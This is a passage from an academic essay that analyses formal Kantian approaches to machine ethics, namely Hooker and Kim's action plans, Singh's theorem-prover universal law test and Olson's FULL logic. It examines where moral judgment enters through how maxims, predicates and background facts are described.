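Hooker and Kim also raise the case of a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison and so raise its share price. If 10,000 stockholders each gain one unit of benefit, they say, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to forbid the testimony, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one stockholder. But Anderson and Anderson's rules set thresholds for separate duties and do not add up the scores, so a rule could forbid the false testimony however many people profited.

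### Action plans

Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the difference between action and mere behavior. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they treat behavior as action only if the agent's reasons can explain it. A hiccup is mere behavior because it has causes but nobody hiccups for a reason. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups can count as action because you do it for a reason.

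Hooker and Kim write an action plan as C ⇒ A, where C is a set of conditions and A is an act. The arrow means that the agent takes the conditions together as sufficient reason for A, and so would do A whenever they all hold. Each condition is also needed, because without it the agent would not necessarily do A. The conditions can include both the circumstances and the goal of a Kantian maxim, because the agent's goal is one of the reasons for the act.

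The generalization principle requires that an agent's reasons could still hold if everyone with those reasons acted in the same way. For an agent a, the formula is

◇P[C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))].

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Lying because it is convenient to deceive people fails this test for the same reason the lying promise does.

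The formula alone would let through a tailored maxim. Unlike Olson, Hooker and Kim keep circumstances in their plans, but they require a plan to be as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. If G is a general set of conditions and N a narrow one, the requirement is:

If G ⇒ A is an action plan, and N implies G but G does not imply N, then N ⇒ A is not an action plan.

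### The ambulance driver

An ambulance driver with no emergency to attend to is stuck in traffic, and he uses his siren and lights to get to a meeting. His action plan seems to have three conditions:

1. I am late for an appointment with my boss.
2. The traffic will make me late unless I use the siren and lights.
3. I can get away with using them when there is no medical emergency.

If every ambulance driver adopted this plan, the misuse would still be rare, since drivers are seldom late for an appointment with their boss because of heavy traffic. The city would therefore have little reason to look for it. The driver can rationally believe that condition 3 would still hold, so the plan passes.

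Hooker and Kim then ask what he would do if engine trouble had made him late to pick up his children from day care. If he has no particular reason to use the siren in one case and not in the other, his real conditions are more general:

1. It is really important to be on time.
2. I will be late unless I use the siren and lights.
3. I can get away with using them when there is no medical emergency.

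If every driver adopted this plan, misuse would be common, and the city would monitor its drivers and crack down. Condition 3 would then be false, so the plan fails. Because the driver accepts the general plan, the narrow one does not count as his action plan, and he cannot use it to defend what he did.

The narrow conditions imply the general ones only if we add that the driver's appointments with his boss are really important. This is the driver's own evaluation of his interests, and a programmer can record it without agreeing with it.

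Hooker and Kim point out that without the generality requirement they would have to conclude that misusing the ambulance is generalizable. On its own, this argument would amount to choosing a description to get the verdict they wanted. Their other reason, that the narrow conditions misreport why the driver used the siren, does not depend on the verdict.

In the 2019 paper, the misuse is in the program of a self-driving ambulance. The designer writes a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each hour of the day. One instruction might tell the ambulance to use the siren on a certain route between two clinics from 9 to 10 a.m., even though the patient's trip is not an emergency. Each instruction passes because it applies to so few trips. The general plan, to use the siren whenever it would speed up a non-emergency trip, fails because other drivers would learn to ignore ambulances.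 Here the code provides the evidence for the general plan, since the instructions differ only in place, time and route.

### Test propositions and the stolen watch

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use both ethics and observation to evaluate an action plan. Applying the generalization formula to the plan produces a test proposition, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Its truth is an empirical question, so people or machine learning systems can look for evidence. Kim and his coauthors want to stop designers from inferring what a machine ought to do from what people actually do.

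In their main example, a shopper sees watches on open display and steals one. His conditions for stealing are that he would like an item on display and can get away with stealing it. The test proposition is that he can rationally believe that everyone who meets these conditions could steal while he still meets them and steals too. To check this, a researcher could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. If they would install security systems, the shopper could not get away with stealing, and the proposition is false.

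Kim and colleagues write "an item" in the plan instead of "a watch" because, they say, the shopper's justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. This is a claim about the shopper's reasons, and it would be false of a collector who steals only watches. The collector's plan would fail too, because shops would lock up their watches.

If we replace the morally loaded term "steal" with "take without paying", the test proposition is still false. The result changes if we shorten the description of the act to "take". If everyone who wants an item and could get away with not paying for it takes one, they might all still pay. In that case shops would have no reason to add security, and the plan would pass. The generality requirement does not prevent this, because it compares sets of conditions for the same act. Hooker and Kim could answer that the shopper decided to take the watch without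 paying, and that a plan that omits "without paying" misdescribes his reasoning, but they would then be relying on O'Neill's solution.

Someone therefore has to write the action plan before anyone can derive a test proposition from it. Kim and colleagues think a program could derive the proposition. Hooker and Kim concede that people must identify the most general plans, but they say their method uses human judgment "only in matters of fact".

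### Is the most general plan a matter of fact?

An agent's most general plan depends on what the agent would do in other cases, such as being late for day care. As with O'Neill's check on details, this question is psychological, not moral, even if it sometimes has no definite answer.

The agent's choices also limit how general a plan can be. Kim and colleagues test a plan to use an ambulance's siren and lights whenever they would help it reach its destination sooner. This plan covers non-emergency trips as well as emergencies, and it fails if other drivers would respond by ignoring sirens. A designer who would use the siren only in emergencies does not accept that plan. Her most general plan includes the emergency as a condition, and it can pass even though the wider plan fails.

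The requirement also depends on which predicates are available. Suppose a driver uses the siren both when a patient is in danger and when he is in a hurry himself. If the vocabulary contains only these two conditions, he has two plans, and the one for patients can pass while the other fails. If a programmer adds the predicate "the trip is urgent", which is true in both cases, a single, more general plan may replace both. That plan fails, so the driver would act wrongly even when he uses the siren for a dying patient.

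The driver's behavior is the same with either vocabulary. A programmer who removes "urgent" because ambulances obviously should use their sirens for dying patients has made a moral judgment. The programmer might instead remove it because the driver would keep using the siren for patients even if he stopped using it for himself. That would show that the driver has two separate reasons, and the programmer would not have to judge which of them is good. In principle, then, a programmer could choose the predicates on factual grounds, but would need a vocabulary rich enough to express every distinction the agent makes.

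An agent who sincerely holds narrow reasons is harder to deal with. Suppose a driver would use the siren only to reach an appointment with his boss, and never for his children. The narrow plan is then his most general plan, and it passes, as does the maxim of Milkman's man who would make only one false promise in his life. Hooker and Kim cannot reject the driver's reasons as arbitrary, because they say reasons need only be coherent enough to explain the act, not good or convincing. To exclude his plan, they would need a standard for which distinctions an agent may make, and that standard could well be moral.

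Hooker and Kim have another defense, because a plan must satisfy two further principles. One requires respect for other people's autonomy. The other is utilitarian, and requires an act to produce at least as much expected utility as any other ethical act available. Speeding through traffic to a meeting probably endangers other people more than it benefits the driver, so the utilitarian principle would probably forbid it. This defense relies on a moral principle about whose welfare counts, though not on a moral judgment about how to describe the act.

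### Other people's plans

The principle of autonomy forbids an action plan that interferes with other people's ethical action plans unless they have given informed consent. Hooker and Kim use it to reconsider the patient who refuses her medicine. They conclude that notifying the supervisor does not violate her autonomy because, even if she prefers that the supervisor not know, a preference is not an action plan. They also assume that notifying produces more expected utility, since taking the medicine on time would make her more comfortable. Notifying is therefore the better choice under their principles, but the ethicists judged against it.

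This result depends on how the programmer describes what the patient wants. If the patient has resolved "When I refuse a medicine, I will keep it from the staff", her plan has a condition and an act, and notifying the supervisor appears to interfere with it. Whether she has made this resolution is a fact about her that someone has to find out. A programmer who assumes that she merely has a wish has already decided the question of autonomy.

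Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whether coercion violates autonomy can depend "on precisely how action plans are formulated". In their example, a pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing a car, and a rescuer drags them back. The rescuer has interfered with the pedestrian's plan if it was simply to cross the road, but not if it was to cross when no car is coming. We can choose between these descriptions by asking whether the pedestrian would have crossed after seeing the car, which is not a moral question.

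*AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald 2022) raises an objection that also depends on how plans are worded. Two guests at a party both plan to eat the last slice of brie, and the one who reaches it first does nothing wrong, although the other's plan fails. McDonald concludes that the principle of autonomy is too strict. The objection works if the slower guest planned to eat the slice, but not if the plan was to eat it unless someone else had taken it.

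### McDonald's objections

McDonald doubted that a machine could apply these principles. To use the generalization formula, it would have to judge what is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. McDonald thought this required a more general intelligence than AI systems had in 2022.

Hooker and Kim's 2018 proposal left such questions to the programmer, so it didn't need a machine to answer them, though language models have since become much better at doing so. Surveys of shop owners could also replace some of the imagining. A belief about how shop owners would react to theft can be rational or irrational without being a moral judgment. This objection therefore concerns what machines can do, and does not show that choosing a description requires moral judgment.

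McDonald also objects that a machine would have to know which conditions an agent takes to justify an act, and so would need to understand human psychology. This is less serious when the programmer is the agent, since programmers can state their own reasons, though they may deceive themselves about them. It is more serious for the principle of autonomy, because a robot would need to know the plans of patients and pedestrians it has never encountered.

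The problem is also serious for a machine that forms its own plans. Hooker and Kim hold that the output of a robot's neural network causes its behavior but is not a reason for it. A truly autonomous machine would also have to supply reasons, and they call building one "an extremely daunting challenge". In the meantime, a designer can write the plan "If the network recommends the siren, use the siren" and investigate what would happen if all ambulances followed the network. The designer can write this plan without choosing which features of a trip matter, but then has to predict the behavior of a network whose workings are hard to understand.

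McDonald's last objection is that the principles leave out Kant's requirement never to treat a person merely as a means. Suppose all car owners agree that when a crash seems inevitable, a self-driving car may veer toward pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. McDonald argues that this policy satisfies all three principles but is still wrong, because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means to saving the passengers. The last claim is open to doubt because, as in the case of the runaway tram, one of Bentzen and Lindner's two readings would not count the people killed as means.

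McDonald adds that a machine would have to recognize persons to apply Kant's requirement, and that telling persons from things in the moral sense "requires ethical insight". Software might learn to identify human beings perfectly, but philosophers disagree about whether all human beings, and only human beings, are persons.

Hooker and Kim's principle of autonomy protects agents, which they define as beings capable of acting for reasons, so they can avoid the word "person". A programmer could apply that definition without first deciding who matters morally. But a newborn baby has no action plans, so the principle does not protect it. The utilitarian principle could still count the baby's happiness, but someone would have to make a moral judgment about whether that is enough protection.

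## Singh's automated universal law test and the assumptions in its proofs

Hooker and Kim rely on people to write an action plan and find out what would happen if everyone adopted it. Singh's 2022 program uses a theorem prover for part of this work. The prover accepts a conclusion only if it follows from premises that someone has entered, and it can list the premises each proof uses, so we can check which ones affected the verdict.

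### Kroy and Powers

In 1976, Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of Kant's universal law formula and humanity formula. According to Olson, it used the logician Jaakko Hintikka's possible-world semantics and amounted to a Golden Rule that one should not do to others what one does not want done to oneself. Singh describes Kroy's version of the universal law formula as the principle that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This principle excludes special privileges but does not determine which acts are permissible, so a world in which everyone may make lying promises satisfies it.

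In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) suggested that a machine could classify acts as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He warned that this test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The lying promise, for example, produces a contradiction only if we add facts about how lenders would react. Powers considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules to the test. The test forbids very little unless the programmer adds many of these, and then its verdicts depend on the additions.

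A year later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, asked what computational structures such a machine would require and considered three views of how Kant's principle works. On the simplest, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. On the second, it uses commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when we learn that a surgeon's patient consented. On the third, moral deliberation is similar to revising a set of beliefs to keep them coherent. Singh notes that Powers also saw the choice of morally relevant circumstances as a difficulty and briefly sketched solutions from O'Neill and two other philosophers.

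### Singh's definitions

Singh uses a dyadic deontic logic developed by Carmo and Jones, in which O{A | B} means that A is obligatory in context B. Other researchers had already implemented this logic in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. Singh added about 100 lines of code, including the universal law test as a new axiom.

The main definitions concern a maxim M = (C, A, G), made up of circumstances, act and goal, and a person s:

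- **Willing.** s wills M when C → A(s), so that s does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
- **Effectiveness.** M is effective for s when (s wills M) ↔ G, so that the goal comes about if s wills the maxim and not otherwise. Olson later replaced this with an account based on causes.
- **Universalizability.** M is not universalizable when (everyone wills M) → (M is not effective for s).
- **Well-formedness.** M is well-formed for s when ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)).

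The axiom prohibits any maxim that is well-formed at every possible world and not universalizable. None of the four definitions contains a moral term.

Singh added the well-formedness rule after finding that the axiom was inconsistent without it. The rule is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh argues that such a maxim cannot guide anyone's action. A programmer can apply this structural requirement without making a moral judgment.

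For the same reason, the rule does not exclude tailored maxims. Being named John Doe does not imply lying or getting money, so "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" satisfies the rule as Singh explains it. Singh accepts that Kant's test allows this maxim but should prohibit it. One solution would be to call the name morally irrelevant, but Singh points out that this requires a definition of moral relevance, and leaves the problem to future work.

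The formulas treat John Doe differently from Singh's discussion of him, because only the act has a variable for the person. The circumstances are a sentence that is true or false for a whole world. If that sentence is "John Doe needs money", then "everyone wills the maxim" means that everyone promises falsely whenever John Doe needs money, including people with other names and people who need no money. Similarly, if a lifeguard resolves to dive in when she is on duty and someone is drowning, the universal version has everyone dive in. A programmer could correct this by writing C(s) → A(s), so that each person has their own circumstances. But then only people named John Doe would lie, and the tailored maxim would pass the test again.

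### Lying and joking

In the argument against lying, Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe that falsehood. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal.

Singh calls the added premise the "convention of trust", but it doesn't depend on any facts about trust, because if everyone knowingly utters the same falsehood, the listeners also know it is false. Kant makes a more substantial claim in his argument about the lying promise, that lenders would stop believing other people's promises.

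Some of Kant's critics say that his prohibition on lying would also forbid jokes. Singh follows Korsgaard's reply that a joke is meant to amuse and does not depend on deception. In the program, a joke and a lie involve the same act, but the joke's goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. The convention of trust therefore gives no reason to think universal joking would defeat that goal.

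The different verdicts on lying and joking therefore depend on a single clause about the goal. That clause does not always match the ordinary meanings of the words. Someone might tell a friend that he has won the lottery, and find it funny only if the friend believes it for a minute. People might call this a joke, but under Singh's definitions it is a lie. A propagandist might publish several conflicting false stories to confuse people about what to believe. He doesn't need anyone to believe any particular story, so each one counts as a joke. Singh acknowledges that the definition of joking leaves out humor.

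Both definitions can be stated without morally loaded terms. We could replace "joke" with "falsehood whose goal does not require belief" without changing the argument, and whether a speaker's goal requires belief is a question of fact. But someone has to decide that this fact separates the permissible falsehoods from the prohibited ones. Korsgaard bases the distinction on the practical reading of Kant's test, on which a maxim fails by defeating its own goal, so she does not have to assume beforehand that jokes are innocent.

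### The murderer at the door

A murderer named Bill asks where Sara is, and you lie to protect her. Critics of Kant object that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would not believe the lies and would search the house anyway. Singh uses Korsgaard's answer, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Bill hides his intentions, so he supposes that you do not know a murderer is at your door.
2. If everyone lied to murderers, Bill would expect you to lie only if he thought you knew what he was.
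3. He therefore believes you when you say that Sara is out, and does not search the house.
4. The lie still protects Sara when everyone adopts the maxim, so the maxim does not defeat its goal.

Singh says that this makes lying to the murderer a case of "lying to a liar". The new description matters because the argument depends on Bill's deception. If Bill instead openly announces that he has come to kill Sara, she is in the same danger, but Korsgaard accepts that the argument fails and says that you should refuse to answer.

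The argument would also permit lies that protect nobody. Suppose a swindler conceals who he is, but you recognize him and lie to him to take his money. He doesn't know that you have recognized him, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to swindlers. This maxim passes the test for the same reason as the lie to Bill. A programmer who wants to permit only the lie that saves Sara needs a narrower description than "lying to a liar."

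### Which premises the proofs use

The table matches the main premises of Singh's three proofs to the places where moral judgment can enter a formal system. It omits the technical premise that a maxim has three parts.

| Case | Premise | Place of entry | Used in the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The maxim is well-formed. | Moral rule | Yes |
| Lying | The speaker knowingly utters a falsehood for a goal that requires belief. | Vocabulary, and fitting it to the case | No |
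| Lying | Nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters. | Background facts | No |
| Lying | The circumstances hold at every world. | Fitting to the case | Yes |
| Joking | The maxim is well-formed. | Moral rule | Yes |
| Joking | The speaker knowingly utters a falsehood for a goal that does not require belief. | Vocabulary, and fitting it to the case | Yes |
| Joking | Nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters. | Background facts | No |
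| Joking | The circumstances hold at every world. | Fitting to the case | No |
| Murderer | The murderer's maxim is well-formed. | Moral rule | Yes |
| Murderer | The maxim of lying to him is well-formed. | Moral rule | No |
| Murderer | Protecting the victim requires the murderer to believe she is out. | Background facts | No |
| Murderer | People do not believe what they take to be a lie. | Background facts | No |
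| Murderer | People expect others to act on a universal maxim when its circumstances seem to hold. | Background facts | No |
| Murderer | A murderer is at the door at every world. | Fitting to the case | Yes |

None of the proofs uses a background fact about belief or trust, and the lying proof does not even use the definition of a lie. Isabelle can reach the verdict on lying without them because the well-formedness formula is much stronger than Singh's explanation of it:

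1. A conditional C → G is false only where C is true and G is false.
2. A maxim in the axiom must be well-formed at every world. So C is true everywhere, the goal comes about nowhere, and for the same reason the agent performs the act nowhere.
3. Willing the maxim means performing the act whenever C holds. The agent therefore wills the maxim nowhere.
4. So there is no world in which everyone wills it.
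5. "Not universalizable" means that *if* everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the maxim is not universalizable.
6. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim.

Taken literally, the program would prohibit feeding a hungry child just as it prohibits lying. The proof against lying is valid, but it would still be valid if we replaced lying with almost any other act.

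Singh's axiom states when a maxim is prohibited but has no converse that makes the remaining maxims permissible. The proofs that the joke and the lie to Bill are permissible also assume that these maxims are well-formed, so the axiom prohibits them. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", the premises of these two proofs contradict the axiom or one another, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. For the joke, the conflict is probably between the definition and the well-formedness rule. We would normally show that a goal does not require belief by pointing to a world where the goal comes about and nobody believes the falsehood, but the rule allows no world where the goal comes about.

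Singh notices part of this in a comment on the murderer proof, explaining that the commonsense premises go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition on lying to a liar. But failing to derive a prohibition from those premises does not prove that lying to a liar is permitted.

A weaker rule might come closer to what Singh intended. It would require only *some* world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and some world where they hold without the act. Someone would then have to check that the axiom is still consistent and retry the proofs. Singh's definitions and background facts might then affect the verdicts, as they do in the prose arguments. Singh presents the system as reaching verdicts from "minimal factual background", but the printed lying proof does not support this claim, because its verdict depends on no facts about lying. The proof is not evidence of a hidden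 moral judgment either, because its error is logical.

### The eight tests

Kroy's version passed only two of the eight tests Singh used to check the formalization, the ones for adding something to the base logic and for giving everyone the same obligations.

Another test requires that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. A further test requires that obligations never contradict each other. This follows from the previous requirement because a duty to do A and a duty not to do A would combine into a duty to do the impossible, which the logic excludes. Another test requires the system to evaluate maxims, not bare acts.

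The remaining three tests require the system to prohibit acts that not everyone could perform, and to be able to prohibit both conventional acts, such as false promising, and natural acts, such as murder. The tests draw partly on moral intuition. A programmer who revises a formula until it can prohibit murder is using a moral judgment about murder to guide the design. That judgment is general and does not determine how to describe the next case.

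All three of these tests require the system to prohibit something, and none of the eight requires it to permit an innocent act. A formula that prohibited every maxim would pass all three. A ninth test, requiring the system to permit feeding a hungry child, might have exposed the problem with well-formedness. It would also have relied on the moral intuition that feeding the child is permissible.

### Deciding which circumstances to include

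Singh calls defining a maxim a central challenge in Kantian ethics, because someone has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant to the act and goal. Singh writes that this decision "must be informed by social context" and suggests that machine learning or heuristics for "moral closeness" might eventually help.

In his marriage example, Singh attributes the objection that reproduction would stop if every man married a man to a misreading of the social context. The usual correction replaces "When I am a man" with "When I love a man". On the practical reading, though, the first version may need no correction, because the man's goal is a shared life, which he could still have if every man married a man.

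It might fail if the universal law also applied to earlier generations, since the man might then never have been born. Singh uses similar reasoning against the mother who kills crying children to get some sleep, because if all mothers did so, her own mother could have killed her as an infant. The correction would help if the law reached back this far, because a law for men who love men need not have prevented the man's parents from having him. A programmer therefore has to decide how far back the universal law applies before deciding whether love belongs in the maxim.

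In the drone example, Singh's proposed maxim is to bomb "a factory next to a hospital" in order to end the war quickly. Including the hospital may not change the verdict. If every country at war bombed such factories, wars might still end sooner, and the patients' deaths would not by themselves prevent that. The hospital would affect the result if, for example, bombing it made the enemy fight longer, but a programmer would have to enter that fact too. Without such a connection to the goal, the patients' deaths could have no effect on the verdict even if the program had a complete description of the attack.

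## Olson's logic of universal law and what happens when the act is redescribed

Singh's printed proof against lying uses no facts about lying, so the same proof would work against almost any other act. In April 2026, Olson published the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), whose verdicts depend on such facts. Both systems use the practical reading of Kant's test, but Singh ran the proofs in a theorem prover and Olson works them out on paper. Olson claims that FULL can evaluate an act done for a purpose "without built-in moral intuition" if it has enough facts about the world.

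### Willing, causing and acting for a purpose

In Olson's main example, Karli needs money to travel. She considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, although she has no intention of repaying it. FULL has four main expressions for describing such a case:

- Does(a, b): agent a performs action b. Placing ¬ in front turns this into an omission.
- Causes(φ, ψ): the act or omission φ causes ψ.
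- Wills(a, φ): agent a aims to make φ true.
- For(φ, ψ): the agent does φ in order to achieve ψ.

A formula beginning with "For" is a maxim. Karli's is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

The deontic operators attach only to maxims, so FULL assigns no deontic status to an act apart from its purpose. Olson wants a machine to be able to distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for public relations.

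The main rules of inference are:

- **Consistency.** Someone who wills φ does not will ¬φ.
- **Closure.** If φ → ψ, then someone who wills φ also wills ψ.
- **Life.** Someone who wills anything is alive.
- **Acting on a maxim.** For(φ, ψ) implies that the agent does φ, that the agent wills ψ, and that φ causes ψ.

The rule about acting on a maxim expresses the practical reading. If Karli makes a false promise to get money, as a rational agent she must believe the promise is a cause of her getting the money.

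Olson defends the closure rule by arguing that anyone who is committed to a state of affairs and knows what it entails is also committed to what it entails. But the rule does not mention knowledge, so it implies that Oedipus wills to kill his father even though he does not know who the man is. O'Neill's solution has to block this inference.

### Replacing names with variables

FULL universalizes a maxim by replacing its names with variables. The agent's name and every name in the purpose become "all", and any other name in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim becomes

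∀x(Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))).

In words, the law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. "Someone" replaces Jan because the law should not have all these people making false promises to Jan in particular.

To test the maxim, we assume that Karli wills both the maxim and its universal law, and we add a list of background facts. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. Without these facts, even Karli's false promise would pass, because the rules contain nothing about promises. Powers had warned that a consistency test might be vacuous in this way.

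Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent people from tailoring them, but he agrees that context matters and hopes to find a safe way to restore it. Details can still enter through the purpose, because FULL replaces names but keeps every other word. The same purpose can therefore produce different laws depending on how a user writes it. "HasTravelMoney(karli)" produces a law for people who want travel money. In "HasMoneyFor(karli, travel)", "travel" counts as a name, so the law covers everyone who wants money for anything.

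Leaving out circumstances also causes trouble for an example Olson uses to recommend FULL. Karli might cut Jan with a knife to murder her, or she might be a surgeon cutting Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. Olson says the surgeon's maxim passes because cutting willing patients would still save them if everyone did it.

Olson does not write the surgeon's maxim in symbols. A natural version is

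For(Does(karli, cut(jan)), Survives(jan)).

Jan's name appears in the purpose, so the universal law is

∀x∀y(Wills(x, Survives(y)) → Does(x, cut(y))).

When the surgeon's maxim becomes a universal law, everyone who wants someone to survive cuts that person. Jan's parents want her to survive, so they cut her too. If the background facts include a rule that surgery fails when untrained relatives join in, the maxim fails the universal law test. A user can avoid this by replacing "cut" with "perform necessary surgery on a willing patient", but that moves the circumstances into the description of the act, where people can tailor them just as easily.

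### The proof against the false promise

Olson gives Karli three background facts. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

- **B1.** ∃x(x ≠ karli ∧ Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x))). Someone else wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** ∀x∀y(Causes(Does(x, promise(y)), HasTravelMoney(x)) → Believes(y, promise(y))). A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** ∀y(Believes(y, promise(y)) → ¬∃x∃z Does(x, falsePromise(z))). People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one.

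The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that Karli wills the universal law, on which everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise.
2. By B1, someone else wills to have travel money, so under this law someone makes a false promise. By the closure rule, Karli wills that someone does.
3. By B3, if someone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. By closure, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
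4. By B2, promises that nobody believes do not get anyone travel money. By closure, Karli wills that promises do not get anyone travel money.
5. A false promise is a kind of promise. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money.
6. By the consistency rule, she does not will that it does cause this.
7. Now assume that she also wills her maxim. Acting on it implies that her false promise causes her to have travel money, so by closure she wills that it does.
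8. Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

None of these steps uses a premise that lying is wrong. But B3 is false in the actual world, where people believe many promises even though others have lied.

### What if one person has already lied?

Olson's paper does not include the following check. Suppose Karli honestly intends to repay Jan. Her maxim is to make a sincere promise in order to have travel money, and a sincere promise is also a kind of promise. Under the universal law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a sincere promise. No contradiction follows from this law and B1 to B3, so the maxim passes.

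Now add one more fact, that a stranger named Smith once made a false promise to Jones.

1. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay.
2. By B2, no promise gets anyone travel money, and that includes Karli's sincere one.
3. Since this follows from the background facts alone, it is true whatever Karli wills. The closure rule therefore has her will it too.
4. In willing her maxim, she also wills that her promise gets her travel money.
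5. This is a contradiction, so her sincere promise is impermissible.

One lie by a stranger thus makes it wrong for anyone to borrow travel money on an honest promise. Olson's proof does not require other people to lie, because Karli's maxim implies that she makes a false promise, and by B3 that alone destroys all trust. The same contradiction follows without B1 or the universal law, so this proof does not show that the maxim fails because it is universalized.

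Korsgaard points out that a practice can survive when people sometimes break its rules, but not when everyone does. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional defeats, which "all" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If B3 were revised so that people believe promises as long as most are honest, Smith's lie would be harmless.

The proof against the false promise would then need more facts. Under the universal law, only people who want travel money lie, and those who borrow for rent or a car may still be honest. If these other borrowers outnumber the travelers, most promises remain honest and Karli's false promise still works. If a user describes Karli's purpose simply as having money, all borrowers lie and the maxim fails. B3 is so strict that it hides how much the verdict depends on how the purpose is described.

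The closure rule causes a separate problem. Suppose the background facts include that Karli has no travel money. By the reasoning in the third step above, she wills that she has none, so every maxim for getting some fails, including working for it. Standard closure rules avoid this because they apply only to theorems, which hold without any premises about the world. Olson's proofs apply the rule to the consequences of background facts, so a user has to decide which facts Karli must keep in the world she imagines and which she may try to change.

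### Murder and never helping

In Olson's proof about murder, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get the job instead of Jan and hold it securely. Jan's name is part of this purpose, so the universal law has everyone murder every rival for a job they want to hold securely. Someone else wants the job instead of Karli, so under the law that person murders her. But murdering a rival secures a job only if the murderer isn't murdered too. Karli therefore wills both that murdering Jan will secure her the job and that it will not.

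The verdict depends on whether the victim's name appears in the purpose. If Karli murders Jan just to have money, FULL replaces "Jan" with "someone", so the law becomes that everyone who wants money murders someone. It doesn't follow that anyone murders Karli, so the maxim passes unless a user adds a fact that makes her one of the victims. Yet Olson remarks elsewhere in the paper that murdering for money would fail because everyone else would murder you for the money.

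The purpose must also include holding the job securely. Korsgaard added security to the murderer's purpose to obtain a contradiction. However, in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2018) doubts that every murderer has this purpose. If Karli hates Jan and wants only Jan's death, a world full of murderers does not stop her from achieving it.

FULL can still produce a contradiction here, but of the kind found in the proof about never helping. In that proof, Karli resolves never to help anyone so that she will have time for leisure:

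1. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anyone.
2. Nobody can live without help, so Karli wills that she is not alive.
3. Willing anything requires being alive, so in willing her maxim she also wills that she is alive.

Olson classifies this as a contradiction in the will and derives from the same result an obligation for Karli to help someone. Because FULL keeps the original purpose, the obligation is to help someone in order to have time for leisure, which Kant probably did not intend.

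The murder from hatred would fail in a similar way if the background facts included someone wanting Karli dead. Under the universal law, that person would murder her, so she would be willing her own death. If nobody wants her dead, her maxim passes.

Even when the maxim fails, FULL assigns contradictions in the will to imperfect duties, so Karli would have a duty to refrain from such murders only "sometimes, and to some extent". Herman raised this difficulty for Kant's own test, and many Kantians consider it serious. Kleingeld argues that it comes from confusing two kinds of failure to help, only one of which Kant permits. Kleingeld also argues that nobody may ever act on a maxim of killing for convenience if it produces a contradiction in the will. Olson's definition of permission fits that conclusion, because either kind of contradiction makes a maxim impermissible. Only the label "imperfect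 duty" suggests that Karli may sometimes make an exception.

### Do the background facts contain moral judgments?

The three proofs use seven background facts in total. The table separates causal facts from facts about what people want or believe, and marks which are doubtful.

| Proof | Background fact | Kind | Is it doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | Someone else wants travel money. | Psychological | No |
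| False promise | A promise gets travel money only if the other person believes it. | Causal | Slightly, since a friend might give the money out of pity |
| False promise | People believe promises only if nobody makes a false one. | Psychological | Yes, it is false |
| Murder | Murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders you. | Causal | No |
| Murder | Someone else wants the job instead of Karli. | Psychological | Slightly, since Jan may be the only one |
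| Never helping | Everyone wants leisure. | Psychological | Yes |
| Never helping | Everyone who is alive has help from someone else. | Causal | Yes, unless it refers to a whole lifetime |

Olson defends the claims about other people's wants by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not make the claims true. In the murder proof, Jan certainly wants the job. If Jan is the only other candidate, however, Karli plans to kill her before she can kill anyone, and FULL cannot represent who acts first.

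The claim about leisure has to hold for everyone. If one person did not care about leisure, the universal law would leave that person free to help Karli, and she might survive. Olson notes that the claim about help is most plausible for infants and the sick. A healthy adult might live for some time after all help stopped, so the proof works better if the universal law also applied when Karli was a baby.

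None of the seven facts is a claim about what is right, wrong or important, and the doubtful ones are doubtful as claims about human behavior. To that extent, Olson is right that the proofs do not assume their moral conclusions. But the meaning of "murder", "false promise" or "help" could still include a moral judgment.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, philosophers disagree about whether we can separate the description in a word like "murder" from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought there could always be a neutral word with the same descriptive content. John McDowell argued that someone who did not understand the values behind a word like "chaste" could not tell which new cases it applied to.

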